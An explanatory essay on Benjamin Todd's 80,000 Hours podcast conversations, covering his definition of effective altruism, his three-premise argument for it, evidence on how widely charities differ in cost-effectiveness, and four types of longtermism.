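# Benjamin Todd on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: effective altruism, longtermism and doubts about career advice

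## The conversations and what Todd means by effective altruism

Benjamin Todd is the co-founder and president of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good. It grew out of a student society at Oxford and is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It offers free online research, one-to-one advice, a job board and a podcast of long interviews. According to The One You Feed, another podcast that has interviewed Todd, 80,000 Hours has over 50 staff and reaches 4 million people a year. Todd was its chief executive for ten years, until 2022. Colleagues have interviewed him on its podcast about effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, and about where its career advice might be wrong.

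80,000 Hours lists five episodes with Todd in the archive of its main show, and a sister show, 80k After Hours, has a sixth:

- Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours*, go through the organisation's advice from end to end. Rob Wiblin, then director of research, interviewed Todd in November 2019, and the episode, number 71, came out on 3 March 2020. (Keiran Harris produced it.)
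- Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, discuss ways of helping the far future and possible mistakes in the advice. The interviewer was Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours who had come from academic philosophy. It came out on 1 September 2020.
- Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism*, cover what the movement is, what people get wrong about it and why it might matter. Koehler was again the interviewer; 21 September 2020.
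- Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, ask which skills the movement is short of. Koehler again; 12 November 2020.
- 80,000 Hours (2023) released a conversation about its own history in December 2023, a year and a half after Wiblin recorded it with Todd.
- Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, returned to the career advice in May 2026 (episode 244), around the time of Todd's book on the subject. Zershaaneh Qureshi was the interviewer.

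Wiblin introduced Todd's three conversations with Koehler but took no part in them. Each time, he warned listeners that Todd's remarks were not official positions of 80,000 Hours, and he described the two September episodes as more off the cuff than usual for the show. The warning applies particularly to Todd's figures, since several are guesses and the editors corrected some in the transcript.

Four terms come up throughout the conversations. Longtermism is the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the very long-term future, by which Todd means thousands or even millions of years. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of the future's value. Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials and reputation that let a person do more good later. Personal fit is how well a person can expect to do in a given career.

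### How 80,000 Hours began

Todd arrived at Oxford as a climate campaigner and studied physics and philosophy. In the history conversation, he recalled a college talk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord began with the roughly £20,000 that Britain's National Health Service will pay for one year of healthy life. He then showed graphs of options that were ten times as cost-effective, then a hundred times, until the best looked perhaps a thousand times as cost-effective. About a week later Todd signed the pledge of Ord's new organisation, Giving What We Can, to give away 10% of his income. He thinks he was its first member from outside the founding group.

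Todd reasoned that if charities differ by a factor of a thousand, careers presumably do too, since a person can at least choose to work for a better charity. He offered to give a talk on this and found that William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, was planning the same one. They gave it together in February 2011 to an audience of twenty or so. MacAskill argued for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Todd argued that research, government policy and advocacy could do even more good, though he says no one remembered his half. About six people in the audience later made large changes to their careers, and some of them suggested starting an organisation. It began that summer as High Impact Careers and was briefly called 70,000 Hours. It became 80,000 Hours after a poetry professor told Todd that 80,000 had a better rhythm.

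Near graduation, Todd had an offer from an investment firm and was also considering a doctorate in climate economics. He stayed with 80,000 Hours because of what Wiblin and colleagues call the multiplier argument, which is that persuading one person to move into a very high-impact career does about as much good as having such a career oneself, so an adviser who persuades one person a year does as much good as many such careers. This holds only if the people who switch would not have found those careers anyway. Todd has said that he ignored career capital in choosing, because the group had not yet thought of the idea. If he had known of it, he might have picked finance for the credentials. He now believes he gained more career capital by staying, so his two mistakes cancelled out.

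### Todd's definition

Todd told Koehler that effective altruism had been around since about 2012 and that its supporters had still not explained it well. He defines it as "seeking the best ways to contribute to the common good". He divides this into an intellectual project, a field of research into what the best ways are, and a practical project, a social movement that acts on the current answers. Koehler asked whether the research is part of effective altruism only because it leads to better action later. Todd agreed that the two could be seen as one project, but kept the division because an academic field and a movement are so different in character.

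The division and the account of the common good behind it come from *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). MacAskill treats defining the term as a kind of engineering. A good definition should match what people in the movement do and how its leaders understand it. It should also be useful to the public, which means that people with many different moral views should be able to accept it. He defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and then using the findings to improve the world. He understands "the good" in "tentatively impartial and welfarist" terms.

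Impartial means that everyone's interests count equally, and welfarist means that what counts is how well lives go. MacAskill combines the two in one condition. Two possible worlds containing exactly the same finite set of individuals are equally good if each individual in the first can be paired with one in the second who is equally well off. For example, if Ann has a wellbeing of 10 and Bob of 2 in one world, and they swap in the other, neither world is better, because it doesn't matter who has the good life. Adding a pristine forest to one of them wouldn't improve it either, if the forest made nobody's life go better. The condition doesn't determine whether a world in which both had 6 would be better, so utilitarians, who add up wellbeing, and egalitarians, who also care how evenly it is spread, can both accept it.

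The condition excludes people who value art or biodiversity for its own sake, or who give more weight to the welfare of their compatriots. MacAskill accepts this because a definition open to every view of the good would let in white supremacists. The definition adopts the focus on wellbeing only "tentatively", and he says the movement would revise it if other goods turned out to be part of the best way to do good. This was the least popular part of the definition among the movement's leaders, of whom 52.5% favoured it in a 2015 survey and 25% opposed it. Koehler suspects that other things matter too, such as having true beliefs, but thinks that reducing suffering is important enough on any view to be a safe use of resources. Todd assumes that people care about the common good alongside their friends, their families and a fulfilling life, and does not ask them to care only about the common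 good.

He departs from MacAskill in one respect by leaving "evidence and reason" out of the definition. He thinks people should look for the best ways of helping by whatever means work. Koehler asked whether that would include a crystal ball if it turned out to be the best method, and Todd said yes. He favours evidence but thinks putting it up front has misled people.

### Three misreadings

Todd's main example of a misunderstanding came from a recent interview with Ord, in which the podcaster Sam Harris defined effective altruism as doing what most helps "the people who are most in need alive today". That definition excludes helping future generations and perhaps any work on existential risk, although Ord had helped to create the movement and had just published a book on that subject. Todd added that Harris was a sympathetic observer whose definition was otherwise fairly accurate. Others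 made three separate mistakes at once by taking effective altruism to be the claim that we should donate money to well-tested programmes for the world's poorest people.

One is that the movement is only about global poverty. Todd put the share of its money going to global health at about 30%, and later at a third or 40%. He guessed that the share among people changing careers was 10%. The rest went mostly to existential risks, with some for factory farming, research into priorities, criminal justice reform and other causes. MacAskill gives firmer figures for 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, spent 42% of its grants on global health and development, 15% on risks from advanced AI, and 10% each on pandemics and farm animals. In a survey of members, 41% named extreme poverty as a top priority, more than any other cause. So Todd is right that most of the effort went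 elsewhere, but critics could reasonably see poverty as the movement's biggest concern in those years.

Todd counts careers, advocacy and political campaigns as ways of contributing, though people also assume that effective altruism is only about donating. 80,000 Hours exists because careers are one of those ways. MacAskill reports that the organisation recommended long-term earning to give to only about 15% of altruistic graduates who could be happy in many kinds of work. Earning to give was more popular than that advice would suggest in a 2015 survey of members. Most had other career plans, but it was the most common single plan, at 36%, ahead of research at 25%.

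Todd seemed most bothered by the mistaken belief that effective altruists support only what researchers have tested in randomised trials, such as malaria nets. He contrasted this evidence-backed giving with what Open Philanthropy calls a hits-based approach, which is closer to investing in start-ups. The donor expects most of the good to come from a few exceptional successes and tries to find them by argument and rough calculation, often with little direct evidence. Todd had in mind projects with perhaps a 10% chance of being amazing. Koehler made him clarify that the other 90% of outcomes should be neutral or mildly good, because many people in the movement strongly oppose gambles that could do serious harm. Todd believed that more of the movement's resources were already going to hits-based work than to the evidence-backed kind.

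Todd's deeper reason for playing down trials is that development economists were already running them before effective altruism took them up. He thinks the movement added large questions that call more for philosophical argument than for data, such as whether the far future should come first or whether to spend resources now or save them. Koehler was not entirely persuaded, and suggested that effective altruism might be distinctive for constantly asking whether a project really beats saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation. Anyone who asks that seriously will look for evidence. Todd replied that the best available evidence is often a philosophical argument or expert opinion, which is not what most people mean by "evidence". MacAskill keeps the word in his definition but makes a similar point, that no trial can measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries.

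Todd explained all this by saying that the idea is abstract, so people remember the most gripping examples, and that far more of them have read press coverage than the movement's own writing. He said that coverage followed publicity between 2011 and about 2016 for Giving What We Can, the charity evaluator GiveWell, MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, and the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer is known for a thought experiment that compares failing to give to the poor with walking past a child drowning in a pond. Todd guessed that Singer got ten times as much search traffic as effective altruism; the editors corrected this to about four times.

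That list omits Todd's own organisation, 80,000 Hours, whose history he discussed in a conversation it recorded in 2022. In November 2011 its founders pitched MacAskill's paper on earning to give to the press, arguing that bankers who donate could do more good than doctors or charity workers. MacAskill went on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, and the team stayed up all night to build a website in time. The story spread, and for years afterwards people thought of 80,000 Hours as the earning-to-give organisation. Todd now considers this a mistake. He said university talks could have attracted the people who were seriously interested, while the media shaped everyone else's impression and brought in few who would act.

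### Whether effective altruism includes a duty to give

Todd met many people who said they could never be effective altruists because they did not want to give all their money away, which he calls another misconception. He told Koehler and colleagues that the movement's question is how to help others most effectively if you want to give some time or money. Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about how much we owe to others, and he does not expect effective altruists to settle that. They have something newer to offer on how much ways of helping differ in effectiveness.

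He also cited a poll, saying that MacAskill had asked lots of people in the community and that on average they agreed obligation did not belong in the definition. The figures in MacAskill are narrower, because they come from the 2015 survey of leaders, 80% of whom opposed including any requirement to sacrifice, with 12.5% in favour. When a 2017 survey asked 1,843 ordinary members whether they saw effective altruism more as an opportunity or as an obligation, 56.5% chose "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7% chose "opportunity". Two years earlier, when "both" was an option, it was the most popular answer. People can feel a duty and still want a definition without one, and the 2017 sample was self-selected, but these results do not support Todd's suggestion that the people who practise effective altruism would all leave obligation out.

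MacAskill has better arguments than the poll for leaving obligation out of the definition. A definition with no "ought" in it is compatible with any moral view, and staff at Giving What We Can found that more people took the pledge when they presented it as an opportunity. MacAskill would also exclude the weaker, conditional claim that people who have decided to use some resources for good ought to use them in the best way. Koehler proposed almost exactly this claim, and Todd was more relaxed about it than MacAskill is.

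Koehler's main objection was that if some ways of helping do vastly more good than people had supposed, as the movement has found, then common sense suggests a stronger obligation to help than if nobody could do much. Koehler had felt this on first encountering the ideas. Todd accepted the connection and said that many people do decide to give more once they see how much good their giving can do. He only wanted to keep the inference out of the definition and let people draw it if they wish.

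Some writers, including Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, want the core itself to include a moral claim. Berkey's *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (2020) observes that because effective altruism is both a philosophy and a movement, its members have to decide which commitments are essential partly with movement-building in mind. His *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations* concludes that effective altruists have reason to reject the non-normative accounts that some of their prominent colleagues favour.

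In *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, Richard Ngo (2021) offers a compromise: if you could do much more for the common good without major personal sacrifice, it is morally important to do so. This leaves open whether doing so is a duty or merely admirable. Ngo suspects that movements can fail by asking too little as well as too much. Koehler replied in the comments that Todd's view is already close to a moral claim, since hardly anyone will admit to not wanting to contribute to the common good, and Todd says that anyone who does want to makes a mistake by not pursuing effective altruism. Ngo answered with the example of someone who cares only about the people of one town. If that counts as wanting to contribute to the common good, this person makes no mistake by ignoring effective altruism. If it doesn't, the condition is more demanding than it looks, and many decent people fail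 to meet it.

Ngo's reply seems logically right to me, and it means that Todd's version can't implicitly serve as a moral claim. It is harder to say whether the definition needs one. By MacAskill's own standard of public usefulness, that depends on which framing leads more people to help, and the experience with the pledge is anecdotal.

### Introducing effective altruism as a question

Todd's advice on introducing effective altruism responds to these misreadings. Most introductions, he said, describe a community of people who give 10% of their income to charities such as those GiveWell recommends, and listeners take this example for the definition. He would start with the question of which ways of helping others are most effective, then move to narrower questions, such as which global problems are most pressing, what the common good is, and whether it is better to help people now or to invest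 and help more of them later. If one of these interests the listener, the conversation can turn to rival answers, including the argument between supporters of trials and supporters of hits-based giving. A listener introduced to the subject this way is unlikely to mistake one answer for the whole of it. Todd also wanted fewer examples from global health, though he admitted that no others are as concrete or as easy to count.

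Koehler had reservations about introducing effective altruism through questions. Koehler came from a discipline with plenty of debate and not much action, and had been attracted by the fact that "these people are actually doing the stuff". Koehler thought an introduction built on questions should at least make clear that effective altruists try to make progress and already have provisional answers. Todd agreed to bring in the action early, but not first. Koehler also defended global health as an opening example, because it is heavily researched and less speculative than the alternatives, which makes it "the one to beat". For longtermists, Todd preferred a different baseline, cutting carbon dioxide emissions, which he thought cost about ten euros a tonne and perhaps only one.

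## Todd's argument for effective altruism and the main objections

Todd told Koehler and colleagues that he found it "a bit alarming" that nobody had written up a rigorous argument for effective altruism, and he offered one of his own. Its conclusion is that if you care about the common good, it is a mistake not to pursue effective altruism, and a bigger mistake the more fully three premises hold:

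- Spread: actions differ greatly in how much they contribute to the common good. If the best were only 1% better than the average, choosing carefully would hardly matter.
- Identifiability: people can find the best actions with moderate effort. If they can't, or if the search would use up everything they had to give, the better actions exist but are no use to anyone.
- Novelty: the best actions are not what people already do. If this fails, effective altruism is right but uninteresting, because everyone is practising it already.

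Koehler thought the argument was valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. Todd doubted that many people would deny one outright. He thought it more realistic that they would be a bit unenthusiastic about all three premises.

Todd measures the stakes as the expected value of the best option you can find by searching, minus the expected value of what you would have done anyway. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Even a twofold difference can matter a lot, since a career that saves two lives instead of one saves a whole extra person. But several mild doubts can together make the gain from searching much smaller. In an invented example, the best options do ten times as much good as a typical one, but a search finds one of them only one time in five and otherwise ends with a typical option. The expected value of searching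 is then 2.8 times the value of a typical option. Someone whose common sense would have led to an option twice as good as a typical one gains only 40% from searching.

### Todd's reasons for believing the premises

Todd thinks the best support for the argument is an example of something people could do that is far better than what they normally do. He thinks one convincing example is enough to support all three premises. His example was a typical American graduate who earns $70,000 to $80,000 a year and gives away a tenth, or about $8,000. In 2020 he estimated that a "life equivalent", an amount of good worth as much as saving a life, cost about $1,500. At that price, the graduate could fund about five life equivalents a year, or 200 over a 40-year career, without changing jobs.

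The editors pointed out that a life equivalent is not the same as a life. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Malaria Consortium saved a life for about $3,400, which lowers the total to about 94 lives. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the average cost per life saved between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets, so the same donations would now save between 58 and 91 people. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally, but the example holds even if they are off by a good deal.

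Todd's other examples rely on more speculative comparisons. If one problem is 100 times as pressing as another, 40 years of work on it achieves as much as 4,000 years on the other, though he lowered the multiple to perhaps ten for somebody who would otherwise have worked on climate change. He also cited an analysis by the writer Brian Tomasik, in which a pound of chicken or fish involves roughly a thousand times as much animal suffering as a pound of beef. If the analysis is right, it is a good example of novelty, because most people who cut down on meat give up red meat first.

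Neglectedness gives him a general reason to expect such cases. Other things equal, extra work on a problem achieves more when it already receives few resources, because nobody has yet taken the best opportunities. In 2020 Todd said the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change and under $100 million on AI safety research and longtermist AI policy. If the two problems were equally important and equally tractable, an extra dollar would do over a thousand times as much good in AI safety.

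Both figures are now out of date. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates that climate finance reached $2.1 trillion in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives forecasts of what the field's main funders will give in 2026, which add up to about $1.9 billion. The ratio is still around a thousand to one, but the totals count very different things. The climate figure includes electric cars that households bought and over a trillion dollars of private investment. The AI figure includes some money for other catastrophic risks, counts some money twice, and leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. AI safety funding has grown roughly twentyfold, which is more informative than the ratio. By Todd's rule, that growth cuts what an extra dollar achieves to about a twentieth, unless the problem has also come to look more important or easier to solve.

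Todd similarly compared spending on American education, about $1 trillion a year, with all international aid, about $140 billion, though he granted that poor countries have resources of their own. This gap has probably widened. Official aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026).

Large differences in cost-effectiveness should also surprise us less because it is benefit divided by cost, and both vary widely. An efficient market in doing good would remove these differences, because people would take every unusually good opportunity until the remaining ones were about equal. Todd doesn't think existing institutions come close to this. Markets respond to people who can pay, and governments mostly serve their own citizens and plan only as far as the next election. Future generations can't buy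 anything or vote. Charities are supposed to fill the gaps but make up only a few per cent of GDP.

His last argument is historical. The best a medieval peasant could do was to work hard, look after the family and not cheat the neighbours. Educated people in rich countries have far more money than almost anyone before them, and can affect the climate or help to elect the government of a nuclear power. Koehler objected that companies and governments have grown richer too, so individuals might have no more influence than the peasant did. Todd thought this obviously wrong, because people can at least give away a tenth of their income or pool money to hire lobbyists. He is probably right, but the argument shows only that rich people can do a lot of good. Giving would be very important even if every use of their spare money did about the same amount of good, but effective altruism wouldn't be.

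### How much ways of helping differ

Todd told Koehler that it matters a great deal whether the differences are "a factor of three or a factor of 300", and regretted how little anyone had published on the question. In episode 71, he told Wiblin and colleagues about a survey in which people thought charities differed by a factor of only 1.5, though Wiblin remembered the answer as two.

Both were right. The researchers asked 168 Americans how much money an average charity for the world's poorest people would need to save as many lives as the best one could with $1,000. The median answer implied that the best charity was 1.5 times as effective as the average one, and when the researchers asked for this ratio directly, the median was 2. The median among 45 experts on global poverty was 100, though a quarter of them said 14 or less. The same Americans believed that the best charity could save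 a life for $100. This doesn't fit Todd's remark that his donation example shows people can do far more good than we normally think, because people seem to think saving a life costs less than it does. They also seem to underestimate how much the choice of charity matters.

The Happier Lives Institute (2025) estimates that the best charities create about 1,000 times as much wellbeing per dollar as a typical charity in a rich country such as the UK. Donors it surveyed had guessed three times as much. Much of the estimated difference probably comes from the difference between rich and poor countries, so it is weaker evidence of how much charities that do similar work in the same place differ.

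Todd eventually reviewed the data himself, in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). He started with a dataset that Toby Ord had made famous among effective altruists, which compares health programmes in poor countries by the years of healthy life they save per dollar. He then looked for the same pattern elsewhere, comparing the average of the top 2.5% of programmes with the median and mean.

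| Programmes | Number | Top 2.5% against median | Top 2.5% against mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (Ord's data) | 107 | 52 times | 11 times |
| Public health in the UK | about 200 | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies with positive results | about 300 | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in poorer countries | 41 | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | about 20 | 18 times | 8 times |

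A few programmes are far more effective than the rest in each of these, though in a smaller dataset on British schools the best were only about twice as effective as the mean. Todd prefers comparing with the mean, because that is what someone choosing at random can expect. He also criticises a claim he has heard from effective altruists, that the best charities do 10,000 times as much good as the worst. Within a single field this is misleading, because the worst programmes often achieve nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero can give an arbitrarily large ratio.

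These figures are still too high because of regression to the mean, which Todd had raised with Koehler as an objection to effective altruism. Every estimate contains some error. The options at the top of a list tend to be ones that were overestimated, so they usually look worse when someone measures them again.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An estimate says that an option is 100 times as good as the usual one. On a scale of powers of ten, that is a score of 2, and "no better" is 0. Suppose that before seeing the estimate you expected scores to follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of options are between a third as good and three times as good as usual. If the estimate's error follows a bell curve too, you should keep this fraction of the score:

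0.5² / (0.5² + error²)

With an error of 1, meaning that the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, the fraction is 0.2. The score falls from 2 to 0.4, so the option is probably about 2.5 times as good as usual. With an error of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8 and the score is 1.6, so the option is still about 40 times as good. This adjustment can also change the order of options. A careful estimate of 10 times, with the smaller error, shrinks to about 6 times, which is higher than the 2.5 times that remains of the speculative estimate of 100. Todd accepted that regression might therefore favour robust options such as malaria nets.

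Ord's data credited nets with 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, but GiveWell's figures for 2022 imply about 6. Todd attributes most of this fifteenfold fall to errors in the original estimates. Deworming started at 333 years, and by 2022 GiveWell rated it about level with nets. Todd describes that as a tenfold fall, but on his own figures it is more than fiftyfold. Even so, nets are still one of GiveWell's four top charities. The data greatly exaggerated how good nets were but still led people to a very good programme, which is some support for identifiability.

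After his corrections, Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, probably nearer 3. Including research, lobbying and other work that trials can't measure might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, but he has no data on that. He concludes that most people underrate these differences, though fans of effective altruism may overrate them.

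Todd still thinks that problem areas often differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Health data give this some support, since the average programme in poor countries saved more healthy life for the money than the top 2.5% of programmes in Britain. But AI safety and education have no common unit, so estimates that compare them are much more speculative and should be adjusted downwards the most. This is a difficulty for Todd because his largest multiples come from comparisons of this kind.

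### Objections and replies

Todd first discussed the objection from epistemic humility. The average of many good forecasters usually beats any one of them, so perhaps we should defer to other sensible people on a question as hard as how urgent AI safety is. If someone equally well placed has very different priorities from yours, you may be the one who is mistaken. Taken far enough, this argument leads back to common-sense priorities, and effective altruism offers nothing new. Todd replied that if the strong form were right, nobody could ever discover a new priority. A weaker form would still change many careers, because people who consider the whole world's interests often pick climate change, and few of them work on it.

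He added that a panel of experts would probably want some effort to go into AI safety. This reply is stronger than he made it sound. If the panel had given AI safety even 1% of what the world was spending on climate change, the field would have received billions of dollars instead of $100 million or less. Someone who deferred to the panel completely could therefore still have concluded that AI safety was the better place for one more person to work.

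Neglected problems also have drawbacks for the people who work on them. Few people have a passion for preventing pandemics if they have never heard of anyone doing it, and they won't have relevant experience either. The opportunities may also be weaker, since a scientist can win bigger grants in climate research than in a neglected field, and a leader of the climate movement leads more people. Todd treats impact as a product of how pressing the problem is, how good your opportunity is and how skilled you are, and he suspects that more pressing problems often come with worse opportunities. He suggests aiming for a "sweet spot", where a problem is neglected enough to give you an advantage but not so neglected that you can't get anything done.

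Koehler wasn't sure about the sweet spot. The first person to write about climate change might have made a big difference even if nobody listened for 30 years, because the next person had a paper to cite. Todd agreed that the first work on a problem is also valuable for showing whether it deserves more. People who would be bad at the work can donate instead. The objection is more serious the more the estimates shrink. Being half as productive hardly matters if one problem is 100 times as pressing as another, but it reduces a threefold advantage to 1.5 times.

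Koehler's example of an attack on novelty came from the economist Tyler Cowen. As Koehler presented it, Cowen argues that economic growth does the most for the common good and that people serve it best by making a living, which they do anyway. The editors added a correction, noting that it isn't clear from Cowen's own interview on the podcast that he thinks growth is a better option than preventing existential risks. Todd thinks the risks are more pressing. He also doubted that ordinary work is the best way to raise the growth rate, which depends on innovation. Anyone who accepted Cowen's goal should at least invest in start-ups or give grants to interesting scientists, and most people don't.

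A critic could accept that a few options are outstanding but reply that a few big donors have already taken them. Todd said this had partly happened with childhood vaccination, where Bill Gates and several governments had funded the easy opportunities. Funding changes in 2026 test this objection. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion and warned that an extra dollar to GiveWell would now do less good. It also halved the standard for its own global health grants, which must now save a year of healthy life for $100. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell reported lowering its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. The benchmark is the value of cash to very poor people, counting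 only what it lets them consume. So a very large increase in money has lowered the standards by between a quarter and a half, which is a real loss, but plenty of good options remain. GiveWell still expects needs to far exceed its funds.

Another of GiveWell's revisions may matter more for the size of the spread. GiveWell used to rate cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly at one times the benchmark, and now rates them at three to four times. A grant that just clears the threshold of six times the benchmark is therefore 1.5 to 2 times as good as GiveDirectly's cash, though most of what GiveWell funds scores well above the threshold.

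Cluelessness is the worry that some actions have better consequences than others but nobody can tell which. It contradicts identifiability, and Todd noted that it is a problem for more than effective altruism, because it implies that we don't know how much good any action does. Koehler's father made a similar point after reading Peter Singer's essay on famine, saying that every attempt to help will have such crazy side effects that they may all come out equal. Todd mentioned the problem without answering it. In episode 71, Wiblin said there was a reasonable chance that some actions, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, predictably improve the future, and Todd proposed judging specific cases. Todd has answered this objection least fully, because judging specific cases won't satisfy someone who thinks we are clueless about those too.

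### Whether critics address the premises

Todd complained that published critiques, including some in the *Boston Review*, nearly all argue against giving to well-tested global health charities and ignore the underlying idea. But some critics have attacked the spread premise with data from AidGrade, which has a large collection of results from development programmes. The programmes' effect sizes roughly follow a bell curve, without the long tail of outstanding results that Todd expects.

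Todd replies in his review for 80,000 Hours that effect sizes count curing a fifth of patients of a cold the same as curing a fifth of patients of cancer, and that they ignore costs, which often differ by orders of magnitude. In the other datasets he checked, dividing by cost widened the spread. He hasn't done this calculation for AidGrade and can only predict a similar result, but he is right that a bell curve of effects does not imply a bell curve of cost-effectiveness. Todd himself quotes more troubling evidence from the researcher Eva Vivalt, who found that a typical study's result differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. If past results predict new ones so badly, finding the best programmes takes more than moderate effort, even in a field with plenty of trials.

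Todd also expects too much of his critics. He supports the premises mainly with examples, so a critic weakens his case for them by showing that malaria nets or AI safety research do less good than he thinks. He partly conceded this to Koehler, saying that if all of effective altruists' ideas turned out to be bad, the project would probably not be very useful. His complaint is fair when a critic rejects one recommendation and declares the whole idea refuted. As Todd said, a critic who argues that another way of helping would do more good is already doing effective altruism.

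## Four views on how to help the long-term future

Todd's largest multiples depend on longtermism, because they come from problems like AI safety, which matter mostly because of their effects on people who are not yet born. He and Wiblin made the case for longtermism in episode 71, and by September 2020 he had divided it into four types that call for different work.

### The case for longtermism and its critics

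Wiblin gave the argument in three steps. The welfare of future people matters, even if it matters less than ours. There may be a vast number of them, and their lives may be much better than ours. Some things we can do now would predictably help them. For example, if an asteroid were heading for Earth, deflecting it could let humanity survive for thousands more years.

Todd told Wiblin and colleagues that each of these premises "could easily be wrong". He thought the argument still held because it relies on expected value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a trillion people counts for as much as the certainty of helping a billion, so even a modest chance that the future is huge and that we can affect it may outweigh everything else. He thought the neglect of future people strengthened the case, since they would easily outvote us if everyone in history had a vote. Neither Todd nor Wiblin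 was sure that longtermism is right, and they treated it as a bet on an unpopular idea that seemed likely to gain support.

This kind of reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined benefit is large enough. Todd's safeguard was moderation, and he advised against doing things that seem clearly wrong by common sense, however good the calculation looks.

Todd also said that longtermism assumes only that the future could be much better or much worse and that we might influence which, not that it will be good. In another podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism*, he explained that longtermism is about when the benefits arrive, not how quickly we should act, and that very urgent projects may be the best way to produce them.

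The main philosophical objection he mentioned comes from person-affecting views, which Wiblin summed up as caring about making people happy rather than making lots more happy people. On these views, nobody loses out if future generations never exist. Wiblin admitted that the views are popular and a big challenge, but they left the arguments to other episodes. The objection removes the astronomical stakes that the expected value argument needs, though there would still be reason to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

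MacAskill, himself a longtermist, raises a less obvious difficulty in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He points out that if the risk of extinction is high and stays high, we can't expect a long future, so there is much less to gain from reducing the risk. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, forever. On average it will survive nine more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely raises the average to ten, a gain of only one century. But if the risk drops to zero after this century, and humanity then lasts for the billion years or so that Earth remains habitable, removing this century's risk gains about a million centuries on average. So longtermists have to show both that the risk is high today and that it will fall.

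Cluelessness is a particular worry for longtermists, because effects on the distant future are the hardest to predict. MacAskill (2025) defends longtermism against this worry in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. He argues that early choices will probably soon start to shape the future in lasting ways, because people will gain more control over what comes after them and fewer disruptions will undo their decisions. If he is right, some of our effects will last, but we would still need to know which choices are good.

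### From two camps to four types

Todd said that nearly all researchers on longtermism prefer "path changes" to "speed-ups". A speed-up gets humanity to the same future sooner, while a path change changes how good the future is by some proportion. Making a discovery ten years early gives people ten extra years of its benefits, but making a million-year future 1% better is worth as much as ten thousand years of that future. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the clearest path change. Economic growth is mostly a speed-up, though Todd noted that it might also get us through a dangerous period faster.

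Longtermists therefore look for influential times, when what people do can change the path. Todd took three conditions for such a time from MacAskill: a lot is at stake, people can do something about it, and they know what to do. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it, which would make that time pivotal but not influential.

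In episode 71, Todd described two camps. The "targeted" camp thought it had probably identified the crucial events, which were existential risks in the next few decades. The other camp, jokingly called "boring" longtermists because they saw nothing special about the present, combined people who didn't know what the crucial events were with people who thought those events were a long way off. When Todd spoke to Koehler and colleagues ten months later, he had separated the two boring groups and divided the targeted camp as well.

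| Type | What its supporters believe | What they would mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Now is not a special time | Build a movement, research priorities, save money, gain career capital |
| Broad urgent | The next few decades are special, but we don't know which events matter most | Reduce the chance of war between great powers, improve institutions |
| Targeted at existential risk | The next few decades are special because of particular existential risks | Work on AI safety, pandemics, nuclear security and extreme climate change |
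| Targeted at other trajectory changes | The next few decades are special because of events that could make the future permanently better or worse without ruining it | Influence how AI is designed and which values it makes permanent |

The best case for focusing on existential risk is what MacAskill calls the Time of Perils view, which Toby Ord develops in *The Precipice*. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and engineered pathogens may soon give it another. The argument depends on the risk later falling, which may happen within a few centuries if we learn to control these technologies or spread to other planets.

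Todd again used AI as his example of other trajectory changes. Even if AI never causes a disaster, the way people design it might lock in a set of values for a very long time. He imagined that handling it well might secure 80% of the future's potential value and handling it slightly worse 79%, a difference that would be enormous over a long enough future. He still thought this was the least popular of the four types.

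Broad urgent longtermism is attractive if you think Ord is right about the danger but may have missed its source. Todd recalled that an unknown risk was the second or third largest on Ord's list. International cooperation would help with many risks, including ones nobody has thought of. Koehler objected that knowing what to do is one of the three conditions for an influential time, so anyone who lacks that knowledge should be patient. Todd agreed that ignorance is a reason for patience, but thought high stakes and the ability to act could outweigh it.

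Todd says people often confuse broad and patient longtermists. Broad longtermists want to act now to make the next few decades safer, whereas patient longtermists want to give future altruists more resources and knowledge.

### Whether now is a special time

The main disagreement is about when the influential period comes. MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly rather than investing it. He gives two arguments against thinking that we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

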